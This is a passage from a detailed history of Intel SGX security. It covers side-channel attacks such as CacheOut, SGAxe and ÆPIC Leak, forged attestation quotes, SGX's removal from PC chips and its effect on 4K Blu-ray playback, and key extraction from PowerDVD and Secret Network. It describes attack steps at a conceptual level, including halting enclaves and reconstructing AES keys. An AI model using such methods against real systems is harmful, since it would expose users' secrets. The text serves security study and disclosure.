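Researchers kept finding new attacks on enclaves, though most exposed less than Foreshadow had. ZombieLoad, from 2019, picked up data from the line fill buffers, which hold data moving between levels of the cache. The attacker had little control over which data appeared there and could not choose an address to read. Load Value Injection (LVI) used false values to make an enclave's own transient instructions expose its secrets, but it worked only if the enclave contained suitable code. Van Schaik and colleagues note that researchers had tried ZombieLoad and LVI on quoting enclaves that they had built and signed themselves, not on the one that Intel distributed. Plundervolt lowered the processor's voltage until an enclave's calculations went wrong. Attackers could work out cryptographic keys from the incorrect results, but they could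 not read the enclave's memory directly. CrossTalk worked from a different processor core, by reading a buffer that all the cores shared. It exposed only data that a few instructions passed through that buffer, such as the output of the hardware random number generator. That was enough to recover a signing key from an enclave that had used those random numbers, but it gave no access to the rest of the enclave's memory.

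Intel responded to leaks like ZombieLoad with new microcode, which operating systems used to overwrite the buffers whenever the processor switched from one program to another. Intel also changed the circuits in newer processors. In November 2019 it released another patch, against a leak that used TSX, a processor feature that groups memory operations so that they either all take effect or all fail. When a group failed, transient instructions could still read data from the line fill buffers.

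An attack called CacheOut got around the clearing. The L1 cache is small, so the processor often evicts old data to make room. If a program has changed that data since loading it, the processor must first write the new version to the next level of cache, which can take it through a line fill buffer. The attacker waits until the operating system has cleared the buffers, then fills part of L1 with their own data. This pushes the victim's data into a buffer, and the attacker collects it using the TSX leak. Because the attacker chooses what to evict, CacheOut also gives them more control than ZombieLoad did over which data leaks.

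To attack enclaves, CacheOut uses the same page-swapping instructions as Foreshadow. When a page is swapped back in, its decrypted contents are in the L1 cache, and the processor treats them as modified data that it must write back. The attacker evicts them and reads selected bytes. The enclave can be idle throughout, so writing code that avoids secret-dependent memory accesses, as Intel had recommended to developers, doesn't prevent the attack.

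### SGAxe against a fully updated machine

CacheOut had tested the attack on a self-signed quoting enclave. Van Schaik and colleagues then used it on Intel's own Quoting Enclave. Their machine's Core i9-9900K processor had hardware fixes for Meltdown, Foreshadow and the earlier buffer leaks. They installed the latest microcode and the latest Quoting Enclave, which Intel had hardened against LVI. They also disabled the integrated graphics, which Intel considered unsafe for SGX, and enabled the protection against Plundervolt. They left hyper-threading on because Intel considered it safe on this processor.

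The operating system turned TSX off by default. The researchers turned it back on, which was the one change they made that an ordinary user would not. SGX is meant to withstand an attacker who controls the operating system, so this change was within its rules. Intel also regarded the setting as safe, because its microcode forced TSX operations to fail while an enclave was in use. The researchers checked the configuration with Intel's sample attestation program. IAS reported that the enclave was trusted, so a service that followed Intel's verdict had no reason to refuse the machine.

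The Quoting Enclave erases its sealing key immediately after using it, so the researchers had to stop the enclave after it loaded the key but before it erased it. They tracked the enclave's progress by blocking pages of its code in the right order, which caused the page faults that Costan and Devadas had described.

Intel's hardening against LVI happened to help the researchers, because it made the enclave's functions return through one shared routine. They blocked the page containing that routine, which stopped the enclave just after it had prepared the sealing key for use. They practised on a copy they had compiled themselves, then repeated the procedure on Intel's signed version, where they could not use a debugger. They never let the enclave continue, so no defence in its software could act.

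### Correcting the stolen key

The sealing key is a 16-byte key for AES, the standard encryption algorithm. Before encrypting or decrypting, AES expands the key into a series of round keys, one for each stage of the calculation. This series, including the original key, is 176 bytes long. The researchers ran the attack five times and recovered on average 148.6 of those bytes correctly, or about 84%. At the time, they did not know which bytes were wrong, and they could calculate this percentage only afterwards.

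The way AES expands the key let them find the errors. After the original 16 bytes, AES computes each new byte from two earlier ones. Usually it combines them with XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever the bits differ. For some bytes, it first replaces one of the inputs using a fixed table. In either case, any two of the three bytes determine the third.

For example, suppose that the first two bytes of such a group are 3A and 5F in hexadecimal:

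| | Hexadecimal | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| First earlier byte | 3A | 0011 1010 |
| Second earlier byte | 5F | 0101 1111 |
| New byte (XOR) | 65 | 0110 0101 |

If the measurements leave two candidates for the new byte, 65 and 21, the attacker can rule out 21. If neither candidate is 65, at least one measurement must be wrong, and other relations involving the same bytes help show which.

The researchers used this test to discard inconsistent candidates until they had several complete round keys. Any one of these is enough to compute the others and the original key. The whole correction took seconds on an ordinary laptop. The researchers then used the recovered sealing key to decrypt the file containing the machine's EPID key, and the file's authentication code confirmed that the sealing key was correct.

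### A quote that described itself as untrustworthy

To show that the stolen key let them put anything in a quote, the researchers forged one with absurd contents. They wrote "This enclave should not be trusted" in the field for the enclave's measurement, the title of their paper in the field for the developer's identity, and part of "Mary had a little lamb" in the message field, which normally binds a public key to the quote. IAS returned OK and signed its response with Intel's key. A careful service would still have rejected this quote because the measurement did not match any enclave it recognized, but the researchers could just as easily have copied a real enclave's measurement.

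They received this answer from version 3 of the IAS interface, which Intel's official example used. Version 4 returned SW_HARDENING_NEEDED, as it did at the time for genuine quotes from nearly all Intel machines. The messaging app Signal already treated this warning the same as OK.

In another test, the researchers used the key stolen from the i9-9900K on a second computer, which had failed attestation because of a problem with its integrated graphics. The second computer then passed, because its quotes appeared to come from the i9-9900K. A thief therefore needs access to the vulnerable machine only once, and can then use the key on any computer, including one that Intel's service would otherwise reject.

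The researchers had notified Intel of CacheOut in October 2019, and agreed with Intel to publish initial results about its effect on SGX on January 27, 2020. Intel did not release a fix on that date, but told them that microcode updates would follow on June 9, 2020. That was about eight months after the notification, not much longer than the seven months for Foreshadow. But Foreshadow's fixes were available by the time the attack became public, while CacheOut was public for more than four months before owners of vulnerable machines could install the microcode against it.

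### What a forged quote could do to Signal and Town Crier

Van Schaik and colleagues also analysed the designs of two systems that relied on SGX to work out how a stolen key would affect them. They did not attack either service.

Signal wanted to tell new users which of their contacts already used the app without learning who those contacts were. Hashing the phone numbers would not have hidden them, because there are few enough possible numbers to hash them all and compare the results. Signal therefore chose to do the matching in an enclave on its server, and the user's phone checks a quote from the enclave before sending the contact list. Signal's programmers also designed the enclave to hide its pattern of memory accesses. But a dishonest operator at Signal, or anyone else who took over the server, could use a stolen attestation key to present ordinary software as the approved enclave,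 and the phone would send them the list.

A second Signal feature, Secure Value Recovery, let users protect data in the cloud with a short password. Signal combined the password with a long random number to make the encryption key. Enclaves on several servers stored the random number and counted requests for it to limit password guesses. They synchronized the count using the Raft protocol, which assumes that participants may crash but will not send false messages. To enforce this, the enclaves checked one another's quotes. An attacker with a stolen attestation key could join as a fake enclave and become the leader, the one participant that communicates with users. The attacker could then read the random numbers, guess passwords without limit and give users false answers.

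Town Crier supplied data from websites to smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and can pay out money automatically. A contract that pays according to a share price, for instance, needs a source for that price. Town Crier's enclave fetched the data and signed it with a key that only the enclave was supposed to have, and users checked this with an attestation quote. Anyone who could forge the quote could report whatever price made them money. In case one enclave failed, Town Crier's designers proposed asking several and taking the majority answer. With anonymous quotes, this precaution could also fail, because one stolen key can produce quotes that seem to come from any number of separate machines.

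### Can one stolen key endanger every verifier?

The researchers behind both attacks wrote of *Foreshadow* that a single compromised machine was enough to erode trust in the entire SGX ecosystem, because nobody can link a quote to the machine that signed it. Van Bulck and colleagues add that any number of fake enclaves can use a stolen key until Intel revokes it. EPID's designers had accepted that risk. *Enhanced Privacy ID*, an article on the scheme, explicitly excludes from the scheme's security guarantee any key that somebody has extracted and the issuer has not yet revoked.

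The claim is sound for random base mode, where every quote from the group becomes a little suspect, including those from machines that nobody has attacked.

But SGX also had name base mode, in which a platform had a fixed pseudonym for each service. Van Schaik and colleagues point out that Intel did not recommend the unlinkable mode by default. In name base mode, a service could recognise that their forged quotes came from a different platform than the one it expected. In Town Crier's majority vote, ten false enclaves using one stolen key would all have the same pseudonym, so a user who compared the pseudonyms would see that the enclaves were not ten separate machines.

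Linkable signatures limit how often a thief can use a key without attracting attention, but they do not prevent the first forgery. Someone who wants one disc key needs only one false quote, which will look like an honest PC's first visit. The pseudonym also differs between services, so the thief can reuse the key at another service, and the services cannot detect this by comparing records.

They help even less where many users rely on one server. Every phone that checks Signal's contact-discovery enclave should receive quotes from the same machine. A dishonest operator who signs every quote with one stolen key produces the same pattern. Detecting the fraud would require a list, made in advance, of the pseudonyms that belonged to uncompromised machines, and EPID was designed so that nobody had one.

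## Intel removes SGX from PC processors, 2021 and 2022

Intel's Core processors, its main line for PCs, supported SGX from the 6th generation to the 10th. Intel dropped SGX from the 11th generation, whose desktop chips went on sale in 2021, and left it out of the 12th. It kept SGX on Xeon, its server line.

In the datasheet for its 11th-generation desktop chips, Intel listed SGX in one line under "Deprecated Technologies" and gave no reason. Deprecated features often keep working for years while developers move to something else, but in a later revision of the 12th-generation datasheet, which also has one line on SGX, Intel (2025) states that the processor no longer supports anything on the list. Both lists also include TSX, which the SGAxe researchers had switched back on to read the Quoting Enclave.

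Other pages were inconsistent about the cut-off. Intel's specification page for one 11th-generation chip, the Core i9-11900KB, still listed SGX as present. Dell's *PowerDVD unable to play UHD BD video* says that Intel advised against using SGX on Comet Lake (10th generation) as well as Rocket Lake (11th-generation desktop chips). The clearest statement is in an Intel support article last reviewed in April 2022, which gives the 11th generation as the point where support ended.

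Few people noticed the removal in 2021, though by October a forum moderator at CyberLink, the company behind the disc player PowerDVD, was answering questions about it. The story spread only in mid-January 2022, after the German site heise reported that PCs with 12th-generation Intel processors could not play Ultra HD Blu-ray discs. gHacks published *Intel's dropping of SGX prevents Ultra HD Blu-Ray playback on PCs* (2022) on January 14. Tom's Hardware's *Alder Lake Systems Can't Play UHD Blu-rays* pointed out that the previous generation had the same problem. TechPowerUp's *Intel and Windows 11 Deprecating SGX Breaks 4K Blu-ray Playback* (2022) suggested that the discovery took so long because few people with modern PCs also have a Blu-ray drive.

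### Ultra HD Blu-ray

Ultra HD Blu-ray, the 4K version of the disc, dates from 2015, the same year as SGX, according to Hackaday's *SGX Deprecation Prevents PC Playback Of 4K Blu-ray Discs*. The discs use a copy protection system called AACS 2.0, and a player needs secret keys to decrypt them. PowerDVD, a real product much like the film player described earlier, relied on SGX to keep those keys secret and unaltered, according to SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed*. Another system, HDCP 2.2, protected the picture on its way to the screen.

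CyberLink could not move the decryption into ordinary software because, according to its moderator, the licence for Ultra HD player software required hardware-enforced protection of the video during playback, and SGX was the only such method available. On this account, the licence did not specifically require SGX, so another hardware feature might have qualified. Tom's Hardware hoped that the Blu-ray Disc Association would develop one with the PC industry. In September 2024, however, Intel was still telling customers that 4K discs would not play on its 11th-generation or newer processors.

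CyberLink told customers in *Why can't I play Ultra HD Blu-ray movies* that it could no longer feasibly support the discs on newer processors or the latest versions of Windows. It advised anyone with a working setup to stay on a 7th- to 10th-generation processor. It also warned that Intel might remove SGX support from its drivers and firmware, so customers should check that an update kept SGX before installing it. According to Tom's Hardware, CyberLink also recommended Windows 10 over Windows 11, although Microsoft planned to end support for Windows 10 in October 2025.

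This advice was awkward for a security feature because TCB recovery works only if owners install updates, and PowerDVD's customers now had a reason to put them off. Will Dormann, a vulnerability analyst, summed up CyberLink's message in a tweet reproduced by The FPS Review as an instruction not to update the processor, the operating system or the drivers.

Ordinary 1080p Blu-ray discs still played on the new machines, but owners needed an older PC, a standalone player or a games console to play 4K discs. One buyer, RoccoP326 (2022), complained on Dell's forum that he had called technical support four times before anyone told him his new computer could not play his films. He thought PC makers should disclose this on their sales pages, and that such copy protection hurt only people who bought their discs. Some readers commenting on the Tom's Hardware article said they used a program called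 MakeMKV to copy discs they had bought and watched the copies, although the protection was meant to prevent copying.

### Intel's reason and other people's

Intel's public explanation is a brief passage in *Rising to the Challenge*, a blog post by Intel vice president Anil Rao that is mostly about the success of SGX on servers. Rao says only that Intel had shifted its security plans for PCs away from SGX towards "purpose-built security technologies aligned with key PC ecosystem partners and client use cases". He does not name the technologies or mention any attack, and he describes SGX as the most deployed, researched and hardened trusted execution environment. By April 2022, Intel's support article on Blu-ray was referring readers to this post for more information.

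Journalists were blunter about the reason. What Hi-Fi?'s *Intel discontinues support for UHD Blu-ray discs in its newest PC chips* stated as fact that security vulnerabilities had led to the removal, but quoted nobody at Intel. PC Gamer's *Intel 11th and 12th Gen chips can't play 4K blu-rays* more carefully listed the attacks, added that developers had to design software specially for a feature only Intel offered, and concluded that SGX no longer seemed worth the trouble. Tom's Hardware wrote that most PC users were probably better off without it.

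The attacks can't be the whole reason Intel removed SGX from PCs, because Intel kept it on servers and Rao promised it on future Xeon processors. If Foreshadow and later attacks had convinced Intel that the design couldn't be fixed, it would have had more reason to remove SGX from servers that held hospital and bank data than from home PCs.

A lack of consumer uses fits better with what Intel did say. For a year, new desktop processors could not play 4K discs, and hardly anyone remarked on it. Even after the news broke, What Hi-Fi? expected little effect on users, since relatively few PCs have a disc drive. SGX had also been hard to adopt. Developers had needed Intel's approval and a commercial licence. In the blog post *From Data Protection to Competitive Edge*, Echevarria, another Intel executive, recalls that even in data centres the early SGX took a fair amount of skill to integrate.

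The difficulty of patching PCs may help explain why Intel treated them differently from servers. Many SGX fixes reached a PC only through a BIOS update. SGX.Fail describes requiring such an update from people who want to watch a film as impractical. PowerDVD did not require one and accepted machines without the latest fixes, and researchers later extracted attestation keys through it. A cloud company can update its own servers and has a commercial reason to do so. This does not prove that Intel considered patching in its decision, and Rao's post does not mention it.

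Demand in data centres gave Intel a reason to keep SGX on Xeon, but it doesn't explain the removal from PCs, because Intel could have kept selling SGX in both markets, as it had before. Rao names Microsoft Azure, Alibaba Cloud, IBM Cloud and OVH as providers of services based on SGX. One customer, the University of California, San Francisco, used such a service to test medical algorithms on several institutions' data while keeping patients' records private.

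The most plausible explanation is that SGX had too few uses on PCs to justify the work of maintaining it there, and that each new attack added to that work. If so, the press was partly right to blame the vulnerabilities. This is an inference, since Intel has confirmed only the change of plan.

### Updates for the remaining machines

SGX kept working on older processors after Intel removed it from new ones. A 10th-generation PC could still run enclaves, and its owner could get attestation through Intel's service until that service closed in April 2025.

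Enclaves on these machines also depend on software that Intel has to maintain. In release notes dated March 4, 2026, Intel (2026) says that it expects to end service updates for its Windows SGX software by the end of 2026, with a final release in the second half of the year. The plan covers three products:

- the development kit, with which programmers build enclaves;
- the Platform Software, which an SGX machine needs to run them;
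- Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), the newer attestation system that replaced EPID on servers.

The plan includes Windows servers, because the DCAP package is for Xeon machines, but not the Linux versions that Intel currently supports.

The loss of updates matters because some security fixes consist of new copies of Intel's own enclaves. According to the same release notes, Intel once re-signed all its architectural enclaves in response to three vulnerabilities from 2022. If researchers find a comparable flaw after the Windows updates end, Intel may not supply the replacement enclaves that Windows machines need. Without them, a machine would keep running, but its owner could not complete a TCB recovery.

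### Ermolov's fused keys

On August 26, 2024, Mark Ermolov of the Russian security company Positive Technologies announced on Twitter that he had extracted the Root Provisioning Key from an Intel processor. He said he had also compromised the other root key, the Root Seal Key, and that the two together formed the root of trust for SGX. The processor belonged to Gemini Lake, a family of cheaper chips that Intel sold as Pentium Silver and Celeron.

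Intel (2024) replied three days later. It said that the researchers had physical access to their test machines, which lacked current security updates and a write protection that PC manufacturers should switch on before shipping. They had used flaws that Intel had already addressed, some dating from 2017, to put the chip into a privileged debugging state. Intel said that among processors supporting SGX, only Gemini Lake and its successor, Gemini Lake Refresh, were vulnerable to this. It also said that the extracted key was encrypted, and that even someone who broke the encryption could use the key only against the machine it came from.

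Lauverjat explains in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?* that Intel encrypts the root keys before burning them into fuses, which nobody can rewrite. The processor decrypts them with a Global Wrapping Key built into its circuitry. Each chip has its own root keys, but all chips made from the same mask (the stencil used to print the circuits) share a wrapping key. Gemini Lake's microcode had failed to clear the encrypted root keys properly after use, and Ermolov had read the encrypted keys without obtaining the wrapping key.

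Ermolov and Intel therefore agreed about what he had extracted but disagreed about how much it mattered. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* judged that the extraction had little practical significance. Lauverjat, whose company Mithril Security had sold a product based on SGX, also thought that nobody needed to act. But he conceded that the damage was permanent, because Intel could not replace the keys in the fuses. The security of attestation on these chips now depended entirely on the wrapping key, and an attacker who obtained that key could forge attestations. Lauverjat thought that reading it from the circuitry would be far harder than reading the fuses, and that a software flaw was the more realistic danger.

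Intel's point about the single machine is true of sealed files, since each processor encrypts them with its own keys. It is much less reassuring for attestation, because a forger who had the Root Provisioning Key in usable form could pose as the processor to verifiers that have never dealt with that processor. New microcode would not stop the forger, because TCB recovery derives the replacement keys from the same fused numbers.

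The episode also bears on Swami's question of whether the Root Seal Key ever exists outside the chip. Intel says in a support article that it removes all traces of the key from its systems after burning it into the fuses, which implies that those systems hold the key for a time.

On March 31, 2026, the same researcher claimed to have extracted the Global Wrapping Key from a Gemini Lake machine. If he did, he could decrypt the root keys he already had, and Lauverjat's main reason for calling them unusable, that they were encrypted, would no longer hold. To expose other Gemini Lake machines, an attacker with the wrapping key would still have to read the fused keys from each one.

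Intel (2026) responded without confirming or denying that the key was real. It described the work as an extension of the earlier research, repeated that only Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh were affected, and again recommended updates and correct configuration by manufacturers. It did not repeat its earlier argument that the SGX keys were encrypted. Some of the affected chips were already past their normal servicing period.

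Lauverjat had expected Intel to revoke the processors if anyone fully compromised their attestation. Intel instead announced an "informational" change to the service that certifies machines for DCAP, so that its data for the older Gemini Lake version refers to a security advisory, and did not mention revocation. A verifier who wants to exclude these chips can follow Lauverjat's other suggestion and write a policy that rejects quotes from them, patched or not.

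## Products that trusted vulnerable machines, 2022

A patch for SGX protects a film studio's keys only if PC owners install it and the studio's server rejects PCs that lack it. In *SoK*, a study announced in November 2022, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues examined whether this happened in practice. They measured how long SGX fixes took to reach computer owners, then attacked two products that relied on SGX: the disc player PowerDVD and a blockchain called Secret Network. Both accepted machines with publicly known flaws. CyberLink had decided to let PowerDVD run on machines that Intel's service marked as out of date. Secret Network relied on Intel's service, which still rated the vulnerable machines as trusted.

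### Waiting for a BIOS update

SGX fixes for PCs normally came in BIOS updates, which owners had to install by hand. Microcode that the operating system loaded later did not count as an SGX fix, because the processor had already derived its keys by then. A bad BIOS update can damage a motherboard, so manufacturers have to vet each update for each product.

To measure the delay, the researchers downloaded every BIOS update they could find from ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI. The manufacturers' notes were often unhelpful, so they used software to search the files for microcode. They found about 173,000 microcode updates, of which about 5,300 were the first on a particular product to fix one of six SGX vulnerabilities. For each of these, they counted the days between the vulnerability's publication and the fix.

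HP was the fastest manufacturer, with a median of 25 days, and Lenovo was the slowest, with 125. The median across the six manufacturers was 52 days. Some products had the fix before the flaw became public, while others did not get it for many months.

These figures probably understate how long PCs stayed vulnerable. They cover only products that eventually received a fix. The researchers say some never did, but they did not estimate how many, partly because manufacturers sometimes delete old updates. The figures also count only the time until an update became available, and owners may have installed it much later. The researchers could not measure installation remotely and suspected that many owners never updated.

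Developers usually fixed ordinary software much faster. An earlier study found that they had fixes ready by the day of disclosure for 78.8% of vulnerabilities. Microsoft distributed microcode updates for three of the six SGX flaws within a week and for two others in 83 days, but these updates could not restore a machine's attestation status.

### PowerDVD and the cost of turning customers away

PowerDVD gets the keys needed to play Ultra HD discs from CyberLink's server. One of PowerDVD's enclaves sends the server a quote, receives the keys in reply, and seals them for later use. The server accepted quotes with the status GROUP_OUT_OF_DATE, which Intel gave to machines that lacked a security update.

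SGX.Fail, the researchers' website, explains this as a commercial choice. Requiring SGX had already limited which PCs could play the discs. Requiring BIOS updates too would have excluded more PCs, perhaps including some for which no update existed. CyberLink could immediately lose a customer each time it refused a PC, while much of the harm from a stolen disc key would fall on the film studios.

The researchers exploited this choice with Foreshadow, the flaw from 2018 that let an attacker read an enclave's memory:

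1. They took a PC with a Core i7-6820HQ processor and microcode that lacked the fix, and used Foreshadow to extract its attestation key.
2. They wrote a substitute for Intel's Quoting Enclave that would sign any measurement they chose.
3. They ran CyberLink's key-downloading enclave as an ordinary program outside SGX, where they could inspect everything it did.
4. They sent CyberLink's server a forged quote containing the genuine enclave's measurement. The server could not tell the difference and sent them the disc keys.
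5. They modified a plugin for VLC, a free media player, and used the keys to play an Ultra HD disc on a Linux computer without SGX.

CyberLink's other defences also failed. It had used a commercial tool to make part of the program's code hard to read, but the researchers undid this. It had also encrypted the enclave containing the copy protection algorithms, but the key to that enclave arrived in the same reply as the disc keys. The researchers could then publish the first public description of AACS 2.0 and 2.1, the disc protection systems. They thought AACS2 was technically well designed and blamed its defeat on its reliance on SGX.

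AACS has a way to deal with stolen keys. Every disc carries a block of data from which only approved players can compute the key to the film, and a manufacturer can exclude a compromised player from the block on future discs. Discs already sold stay readable with the stolen key. Van Schaik and colleagues recommended that CyberLink divide its customers into small groups with different keys, so that a pirated copy would reveal which group's key to revoke. They expected CyberLink to keep accepting out-of-date machines, since it could hardly count on its customers to keep updating the BIOS.

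### A blockchain with one master key

On most blockchains, anyone can read every transaction. Secret Network, which launched its smart contracts in September 2020, aimed to keep transactions private by running the contracts in SGX enclaves. The enclaves were meant to stop even the owners of the network's nodes, the computers that process transactions, from reading them. By early October 2022, the network had a market value of about $150 million.

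Every node's enclave held the same 32-byte secret, called the consensus seed, which had never changed. Users encrypted their transactions with a public key derived from the seed, and any enclave could compute the private key and decrypt them. Another key derived from the seed protected account balances and other stored data.

To join the network, a new node's enclave generated a pair of keys and obtained a signed attestation report from IAS. The node published the report and the public key on the blockchain. Existing enclaves checked the report and encrypted the seed with that key. The new enclave decrypted the seed and sealed it on the node's disk, so it didn't have to attest again each time it restarted. A node that wanted to propose new blocks of transactions had to deposit about $35,000, but one that only processed them just had to pass attestation.

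Secret Network's designers had its nodes agree on transactions without relying on enclaves, so that someone who broke SGX could not create tokens or directly steal funds. The network's documentation acknowledged that such a person could read private data, but played down attacks on trusted execution environments as mostly theoretical and confined to research labs.

### ÆPIC Leak

On August 9, 2022, *ÆPIC Leak*, by Borrello, Kogler and colleagues, disclosed a flaw in the APIC, the part of the processor that handles interrupts (signals that make the processor stop and attend to something else). When the APIC is in its older mode, software reads the APIC's settings through a range of memory addresses divided into 16-byte slots. Only the first 4 bytes of each slot have a defined meaning, and Intel's manual says software must not access the other 12.

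On the affected processors, reading those 12 bytes returned old data from a buffer between the second- and third-level caches. The data could include an enclave's secrets, since SGX leaves them unencrypted inside the processor. On the ÆPIC Leak website, the researchers compare the flaw to an uninitialized memory read, a common software bug in which a program receives data left in memory by its previous user. ÆPIC Leak returned the data directly, whereas Foreshadow's attackers had to infer each byte from cache timing.

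Only software with administrator privileges can read these addresses, and virtual machines normally can't reach them. The flaw therefore posed little danger to most computers, and a cloud provider's customers were unlikely to be able to exploit it. But SGX is supposed to protect an enclave even from the machine's administrator.

The attack exposed 12 of every 16 bytes in every other 64-byte cache line, or 37.5% (¾ × ½) of a page of enclave memory. The attacker could choose the page with the same page-swapping instructions that Foreshadow and CacheOut had used. The attacker could also recover some of the data the attack couldn't read directly, once the enclave loaded it into registers, because the processor saves an enclave's registers to memory at every interruption.

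Partial leaks can be enough to recover a key. If an attacker has 96 of the 128 bits of an AES key, 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possibilities remain. Borrello and colleagues calculated that a single desktop processor could try them all in under 11 seconds. They also extracted an EPID key from Intel's own Quoting Enclave.

### From disclosure to recovery

The flaw had been public for eight weeks before Secret Network stopped vulnerable machines from joining. SGX.Fail gives most of these dates:

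| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 5, 2021 | The discoverers report ÆPIC Leak to Intel (their own paper gives December 8) |
| August 9, 2022 | The flaw becomes public |
| October 1, 2022 | Researchers confirm that it affects Secret Network and begin notifying the developers |
| October 4, 2022 | Secret Network freezes the registration of new nodes |
| November 2, 2022 | It readmits types of hardware that do not have the flaw |
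| November 29, 2022 | Intel carries out TCB recovery for some platforms |
| January 2023 | Intel's revised date for popular SGX servers and desktops |
| March 7, 2023 | Intel's original deadline for TCB recovery |

Some of the network's users thought ÆPIC Leak did not affect them, because the documentation said that nodes needed a particular kind of server firmware and none of the processors attacked in the original paper supported it. Van Schaik and colleagues bought an HPE server whose Xeon E-2334 processor supported the firmware and had the flaw. The server did not have the fix, but IAS still classified it as trusted. The network also accepted machines that were not servers, contrary to its documentation.

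They registered the server as an ordinary node and received the seed. They then made its enclave unseal the seed and stopped the enclave just after it had expanded its AES key. Using ÆPIC Leak, they read part of the expanded key and filled in the rest as the SGAxe researchers had done. This gave them the sealing key and, with it, the seed.

With the seed, the researchers could have decrypted users' balances and every private transaction since the network began. They decrypted only their own transactions and an encrypted picture they had made for the test. To prove they had the seed, they signed a message with a key derived from it, and they say they then disposed of the main network's private keys. The Block's *Secret Network says it resolved risk from Intel hardware vulnerability* (2022) quotes Andrew Miller, one of the researchers, as saying that they "ended up finding the master decryption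 key for the whole network".

### Why old transactions stayed exposed

SGX.Fail divides the attack into two phases. In the Prepare phase, the attacker registers a vulnerable machine and receives a sealed copy of the seed. This takes no particular skill, but it was possible only until the freeze. The attacker carries out the Exploit phase offline on their own machine and can wait years before starting it. Intel's patch does not prevent this, because an attacker who has the machine can leave it unpatched.

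Secret Network later moved to a new seed, which protected new transactions. Earlier transactions remained on a public blockchain, encrypted under the old seed, and anyone could already have downloaded them. Node operators erased the old seed, but no one could be sure that every copy was gone. Van Schaik and colleagues concluded that users should assume the privacy of all transactions on the existing chain was compromised.

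Secret Network (2022) disagreed, saying in its incident notice that it was confident no data had leaked. It reported that the flaw affected fewer than 5% of the nodes that had joined, and that only about 20 vulnerable machines, including the researchers' own, had joined since August 9. It said it had traced nearly all of the others to known operators whom it considered non-malicious, and had ejected the vulnerable nodes and deleted their secrets.

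SGX.Fail gives the developers' estimate as 4% of the nodes registered before October 4, but explains that this could miss an attacker who was trying to hide. Such an attacker could run a node that wasn't vulnerable and use its enclave to encrypt the seed for a second machine that was. The second machine would have needed an attestation report from IAS before the freeze, but it would never have appeared on the blockchain, which the estimate was based on. Secret Network acknowledged that offline attacks were theoretically possible but called them implausible, without saying why.

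The percentage is also a poor guide to the risk, because every node had the same seed and one dishonest operator could expose everything. Tracing the machines to known operators is better evidence, but it cannot rule out that one of them extracted the seed or will later. SGX.Fail reports no theft of the seed and says that nobody can know for certain whether one occurred.

### Intel's delay and the registration freeze

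Intel had worked out how its service should treat the flaw by August 2022. It added the attestation response for ÆPIC Leak's security advisory that month, according to the revision history of its *SGX Attestation Technical Details*. IAS was still approving machines without the fix in October, and its responses changed only later.

SGX.Fail gives the usual reason for a grace period, that vendors need time to update their machines, and the survey of BIOS updates shows why they might. At the typical pace, half of a manufacturer's products would still have had no fix for owners to install 52 days after disclosure. Patches can also cause problems. In a notice about another group of updates in 2022, Intel postponed enforcement planned to begin on July 19 in its production service and mentioned functional problems on some of the affected products.

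Intel had known about ÆPIC Leak for eight months before it became public, and under its original plan, unpatched machines could have kept their trusted status for another seven months. After the researchers contacted Intel, the company moved the cutoff more than three months earlier for some platforms, so at least part of the original delay was avoidable.

Secret Network's developers also used Intel's service to stop the attack, by revoking their own credentials for IAS. New nodes could then no longer obtain a signed report, and existing nodes would not give the seed to a machine without one. The freeze took effect on October 4, a day after the developers say they learned of the problem. Some of Intel's customers had objected to depending on one central service, but here it let a decentralised network quickly shut out new machines.

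Closing registration also shut out honest participants. To reopen it safely, the developers needed to know which machines had the flaw. Each IAS report included an EPID group number that corresponded to a processor type and microcode version, but Intel did not publish the list matching them. Intel worked with Secret Network and the researchers to block the right groups. If the network had had that list in August, it could have refused the vulnerable machines immediately, whatever status IAS gave them.

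### What the researchers recommended

Van Schaik and colleagues expected more flaws and advised developers to prepare for the next one before it arrived:

- Press Intel for an early TCB recovery, and keep affected machines away from sensitive data until it happens.
- Use several encryption keys instead of one master key, so that a single theft exposes less.
- When a flaw is public but machines are still unpatched, admit only invited participants or hardware known to be safe.
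- Plan how to remove secrets from machines that received them while they were still trusted.

SGX.Fail suggested that Secret Network could freeze registration automatically whenever someone publishes an SGX vulnerability. It also recommended that projects tell users plainly what they would lose if SGX failed, and use SGX as one defence among several. Its main suggestion for Intel was to let the operating system apply SGX fixes fully on EPID machines, without waiting for a new BIOS. Intel had recently introduced a way to do this on machines that used DCAP.

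Secret Network adopted some of this advice and began developing a way to replace the seed regularly. It also restricted new nodes to server-class hardware, but this would have done little to stop an attack that van Schaik and colleagues had carried out on a server. By the time researchers announced new attacks on SGX in 2025, Secret Network had suspended new registrations, limited the network to a list of known nodes and changed the seed.

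Intel has continued to delay its verdicts. In its current documentation for Intel Trust Authority, a newer attestation service, Intel notes that cloud providers need time to patch all their machines. For DCAP, Intel set a 12-month gap between the "early" and "standard" releases of new verification data. Verifiers receive the standard data unless they request the early version, so a verifier that keeps the default may keep accepting an unpatched server for a year after the early data would have exposed it.

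## SGX moves to servers, 2018 to 2025

While Intel was still selling PCs with SGX, it began adapting the technology for data centres. In 2018 it introduced Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), software and certificates that let a company check quotes itself instead of sending them to IAS. From 2021 it offered SGX on its main server processors with far more protected memory, but gave up some of the physical protection that PC enclaves had. Intel later built its attestation of whole virtual machines on DCAP as well. It closed IAS in April 2025.

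### How DCAP certifies a server

DCAP replaces EPID's group signatures with ordinary ones, using the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). Each private key has one matching public key, and anyone who has the public key can check a signature. A chain of certificates, each a signed statement about the next key, gives the verifier evidence that the public key belongs to a genuine Intel machine.

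The chain depends on the provisioning certification key (PCK), which is different for every machine. In *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021) explain that a processor derives its PCK from the Root Provisioning Key in its fuses. Intel has a copy of that root key, so it can derive the same PCK and issue a certificate for it. On the machine, Intel allows only its own enclaves to use the PCK, and the Provisioning Certification Enclave is the one that signs with it.

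A server produces a quote as follows:

1. When the operator installs the server, an Intel tool collects the machine's identifiers. The operator sends them to Intel's Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) and gets back the machine's PCK certificate.
2. The Quoting Enclave generates an attestation key on the server. Under EPID, the machine had to obtain this key through a protocol with Intel.
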